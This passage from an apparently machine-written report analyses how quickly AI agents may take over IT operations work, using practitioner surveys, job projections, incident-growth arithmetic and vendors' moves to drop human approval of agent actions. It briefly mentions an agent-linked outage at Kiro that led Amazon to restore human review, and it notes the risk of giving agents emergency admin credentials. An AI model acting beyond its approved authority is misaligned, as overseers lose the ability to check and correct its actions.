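An agent can't help with some outages because it needs the same network and sign-in system that have failed. In October 2021, a command run during routine maintenance disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another, after a bug in the software that should have blocked it let it through. Engineers couldn't get in remotely, and the outage also broke many of their internal tools. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down. The services were down for about six hours. An agent that relied on the failed network would have been shut out too, although one running inside each data centre might have reversed the command.

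Microsoft advises Entra customers to keep at least two emergency administrator accounts and store the credentials in separate secure places. A company could give those credentials to an agent, but an attacker who took over the agent would then control the accounts meant for recovering from attacks.

### What practitioners report

People who do operations work report that their routine work has increased. Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* surveyed 418 people in reliability roles in July and August 2025. The median respondent reported spending 34% of their time on toil, the repetitive manual work that keeps a service running, and a quarter reported spending 50% or more.

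That is up 14 points from 20% a year earlier, according to Catchpoint's *SRE Report* (2026), a follow-up article. Toil had declined gradually between 2020 and 2024. Catchpoint says it has kept its method consistent for eight years, which makes this one of the few long series about operations work. Such a large rise in one year is still suspicious, because a different mix of respondents could account for some of it and respondents estimate their own time.

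The respondents didn't mainly blame AI. Among those whose organisations had adopted it, 49% said it had reduced toil, 35% saw no change and 16% said it had added some. Toil could have grown for other reasons while AI reduced it. The answers also depend on rank:

| Respondents | AI reduced toil | Comfortable with AI's suggestions during incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual engineers | 38% | 64% |
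| Team leads | 39% | 63% |
| Managers | 55% | 75% |
| Directors | 60% | 86% |

Catchpoint suggests that both groups may be right, because managers get clearer reports while engineers check the agent's output and fix what it breaks. If so, a director's estimate of time saved is a poor guide to how much work is left. The survey also predates most of the agents in this reference, and only 18% of respondents' organisations had implemented AI agents at the time.

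DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, reached a compatible conclusion from a much larger survey. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 responses and described AI as an amplifier of both the strengths of good organisations and the problems of struggling ones. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) summarises the effect on delivery as higher throughput, often with lower stability. Operations teams therefore have more changes to handle, and possibly more problems caused by them.

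A further DORA report, published in June 2026 on returns from AI investment, warns that testing and change approval become bottlenecks when developers write code much faster, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026). Suppose a reviewer spends 10 minutes on each of 20 changes a day, or 3 hours and 20 minutes. With four times as many changes, the same care would take more than 13 hours. The reviewer then has to skim, find help or let some kinds of change through without human approval. Only the last option shortens the list of functions that need a person, although a reviewer who skims contributes almost nothing.

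### Jobs for administrators

The United States had 331,500 network and computer systems administrators in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Network and Computer Systems Administrators* projects 13,800 fewer by 2034, a decline of 4%. O*NET OnLine's *California Employment Trends* nevertheless gives a national projection of 14,300 openings a year over that decade, about 143,000 in total, because people retire or change occupation.

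The Bureau forecast a decline before agents could do much of this work. The Stack reports that the Bureau replaced an earlier forecast of 2% growth with a 3% decline for 2023–33. Vault, a careers publisher, quotes the government's explanation that software developers were taking over some tasks, companies were outsourcing others, and administrators were automating routine ones. The quoted passage doesn't mention AI, although The Stack says the Bureau also noted AI's impact.

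The decline also started earlier. The Bureau's handbook gave about 366,400 such jobs for 2018, so if the editions are comparable, the occupation lost roughly 9.5% of its jobs in the following six years. The projected 4% decline over ten years would be slower. These figures cover administrators at schools, banks and factories as well as cloud companies, so they can't show how many engineers Google or Microsoft needs to run a cluster.

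In August 2026, the Bureau released a ranking of occupations by their exposure to AI. TechInformed notes that the ranking shows which occupations have more tasks that AI can help with, not which jobs will disappear. An administrator whose tasks are highly exposed could lose her job or end up managing four times as many servers.

### Few series with a constant definition

Measuring how fast the list is shrinking requires the same measure at two dates. Very few exist. Microsoft's published totals switch from incidents "mitigated" to incidents in "processing", so they can't serve. The following measures kept roughly the same definition:

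| Measure | Earlier | Later | Covers live operations? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Partly, with no separate figure |
| Best diagnosis score on ITBench-AA | 47%, May 2026 | 56%, later in 2026 | No, recorded incidents |
| Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 and its successor Opus 5.5 | 36% | 54% | No, test systems |
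| Median toil among reliability staff | 20%, 2025 report | 34%, 2026 report | Yes |
| Security staff reporting significant shortcomings in AI | 45%, 2025 | 63%, 2026 | Yes |
| Developers saving at least 10 hours a week with AI | 68%, 2025 | 26%, 2026 | No |

The last row comes from a survey by Atlassian, which sells software for development teams, as described in InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Perhaps developers now judge the savings more soberly, or compare themselves with a year when they already had AI. Extrapolating from the 68% would have produced a badly wrong forecast.

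Measures of what agents can do are rising, while the experience people report in surveys is getting worse. Both can be true, because an agent can improve quickly while the amount of work grows faster or people spend more time checking its work. None of these measures gives the figure needed here, which is the share of all incidents at one operator that agents resolved without a person approving or acting.

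Changes in vendors' approval rules give a rougher indication of how fast the list is shrinking. Between July 2025 and October 2026, Microsoft stopped requiring approval for every action, Google reported its first fixes made without approval, and AWS began letting its agent make approved changes.

All three companies gave their agents more authority within about 15 months. That is fast for production systems, whose operators have usually been cautious. The dates don't show how much work each change affected, though, because removing an approval from a restart that happens twice a year counts as one rule change, the same as removing it from a fix that engineers approve a hundred times a day.

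### If incidents rise fourfold

Suppose people handle all of a company's 1,000 incidents a month. Google projects a fourfold increase in development speed, and if incidents rise in proportion, the company will have 4,000. The human caseload will stay at 1,000 only if agents resolve the other 3,000, or 75%, without people. If agents resolve only 50%, people will handle 2,000, twice as many as before agents resolved any.

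This assumes that the average incident left for people takes as much effort as before. Let *g* be the growth in incidents and *e* the effort per remaining incident compared with today. People's total work stays level when agents resolve a share of 1 − 1/(*g* × *e*). Some examples:

| Growth in incidents | Effort per remaining incident | Share agents must resolve alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | Unchanged | 4% |
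| 59% | Unchanged | 37% |
| Fourfold | A third less | 63% |
| Fourfold | Unchanged | 75% |
| Fourfold | Half as much again | 83% |
| Tenfold | Unchanged | 90% |

The human effort needed per incident could fall or rise. At Amazon Ads, investigations by agents cut resolution time by a third, and a similar cut in human effort would lower the requirement to 63%. But agents take the easy incidents first, and if the remaining ones take 50% longer, the requirement would be 83%.

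The share of incidents that agents must resolve also depends on the share they resolve now. If they already resolve 20% of 1,000 incidents alone, people handle the other 800. Agents would have to resolve 80% of 4,000 incidents alone to keep the number people handle at 800.

The fourfold rise is far from certain. CircleCI (2026), whose service tests and releases software, analysed 28 million automated workflows from September 2025. Average daily runs grew by 59% in a year, but the median team's grew by only 4%. The top 5% of teams nearly doubled theirs, from 6.8 to 13.4 a day. A large AI company is probably closer to the top group than to the median, but even a doubling would require agents to resolve only half of the incidents. Workflow runs are also an imperfect guide, since many are tests that never reach production.

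A level caseload doesn't mean fewer engineers on call. Google's book on site reliability engineering sets a minimum of eight people for round-the-clock cover from one site, with two on duty at a time. A team that gets one serious incident a month needs the same rota as a team that gets ten, because nobody knows when an incident will come. Agents could therefore cut night-time calls by 90% and leave the rota unchanged. A company could shrink it only by letting several services share an on-call team, or by accepting that some outages will wait until morning.

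### Functions that came back

The list can also grow. After Kiro's 13-hour interruption, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access, and its online shop reportedly planned to require senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. These rules require a person at steps that could previously go ahead without one. Microsoft withdrew its Access Review Agent in March 2026, which left reviewers without its recommendations.

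The pauses at OpenAI are weaker evidence that people took work back, since staff could move much of it to older models. If all its models were affected, a company that had lost the people who knew how to do a job could turn to neither older models nor its own staff. Keeping a few engineers in practice protects against this, though it looks wasteful until the company needs them.

Agents also create new work. Dynatrace found that 67% of respondents in SRE roles already monitor AI models, a larger share than work on incident response. Much of this monitoring is of models inside products, not operations agents. But an operations agent is also a production system that can fail, and somebody has to notice when its answers get worse. In Catchpoint's survey, only 13% of respondents were very or extremely confident that they could monitor the reliability of AI components. Some of this work will be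 temporary, as the checking of early automation was, and Google already uses a language model for part of it.

### How short the list could get

There are good reasons to expect the list to shrink quickly. The companies wrote most of the approval rules themselves and can remove them within hours. Google describes some of its approvals as temporary, and Microsoft advises customers to stop requiring approval for fixes they always accept. Attitudes are also becoming more favorable. In Catchpoint's survey, 60% of respondents were optimistic about investing in AI, while 25% recalled being optimistic a year earlier. Grafana Labs, another monitoring company, found in 2026 that 77% of respondents see value in AI acting autonomously, though 15% don't trust it to do so yet.

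Competition adds to the pressure. If one company's agents fix a common fault in three minutes and another's wait half an hour for an engineer, customers will notice. The approver also has to catch enough mistakes to justify the wait. If 1% of an agent's fixes are wrong and an engineer catches half of them, she prevents one bad fix in every 200 approvals. The other 199 delays probably do more harm than one useless restart, but a wrong deletion could do far more harm than all of them.

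The argument that some functions will always require a person starts from the complexity of the systems. USENIX's *SREcon26 Americas Conference Program* (2026) includes a talk by Michelle Brush, a Google engineering director, on why people "will always be critical" to managing that complexity. She expects AI-written code to make systems so large and intricate that they behave almost unpredictably. New kinds of failure would then keep appearing, and an agent's record on past incidents wouldn't show that it could handle them.

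One of Brush's own recommendations weakens the argument for "always". She advises teams to build generic mitigations, such as moving traffic to a healthy cluster, which work without anyone knowing the cause of a fault. An agent can do this even when the fault is completely unfamiliar. A person might still have to find the cause, but could do so during office hours. Complexity could also be a bigger problem for people than for agents, since an agent can read a million lines of logs and an engineer can't.

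Independence and responsibility seem to be more lasting reasons to require a person. Three copies of a model aren't three independent key holders, however good the model is. Somebody also has to decide how much risk an operator accepts, such as whether to shut down a service customers depend on because an intruder might be inside it. An agent could make that decision competently, but the company would still have to answer for it to customers, regulators and courts, and most boards will probably want a named executive to make it.

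Buyers of these products expect people and AI to share the work about evenly. In PagerDuty's survey, 62% expected an even split of operations work over the next three years, and Dynatrace's respondents expected a 50/50 balance for IT in the long term. These are guesses, and people tend to give a round number like 50/50 when they don't know.

The reasons for requiring a person will probably disappear at different speeds. Big operators could largely stop requiring human approval for routine, reversible fixes within two or three years, because the agents are nearly good enough and no standard clearly forbids it. Unfamiliar incidents will need people for longer, and progress there will be hard to track without better figures. Automating physical repairs depends on robots, which are much further behind. People may hold root keys indefinitely, but the four key ceremonies a year take very little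 of their time.
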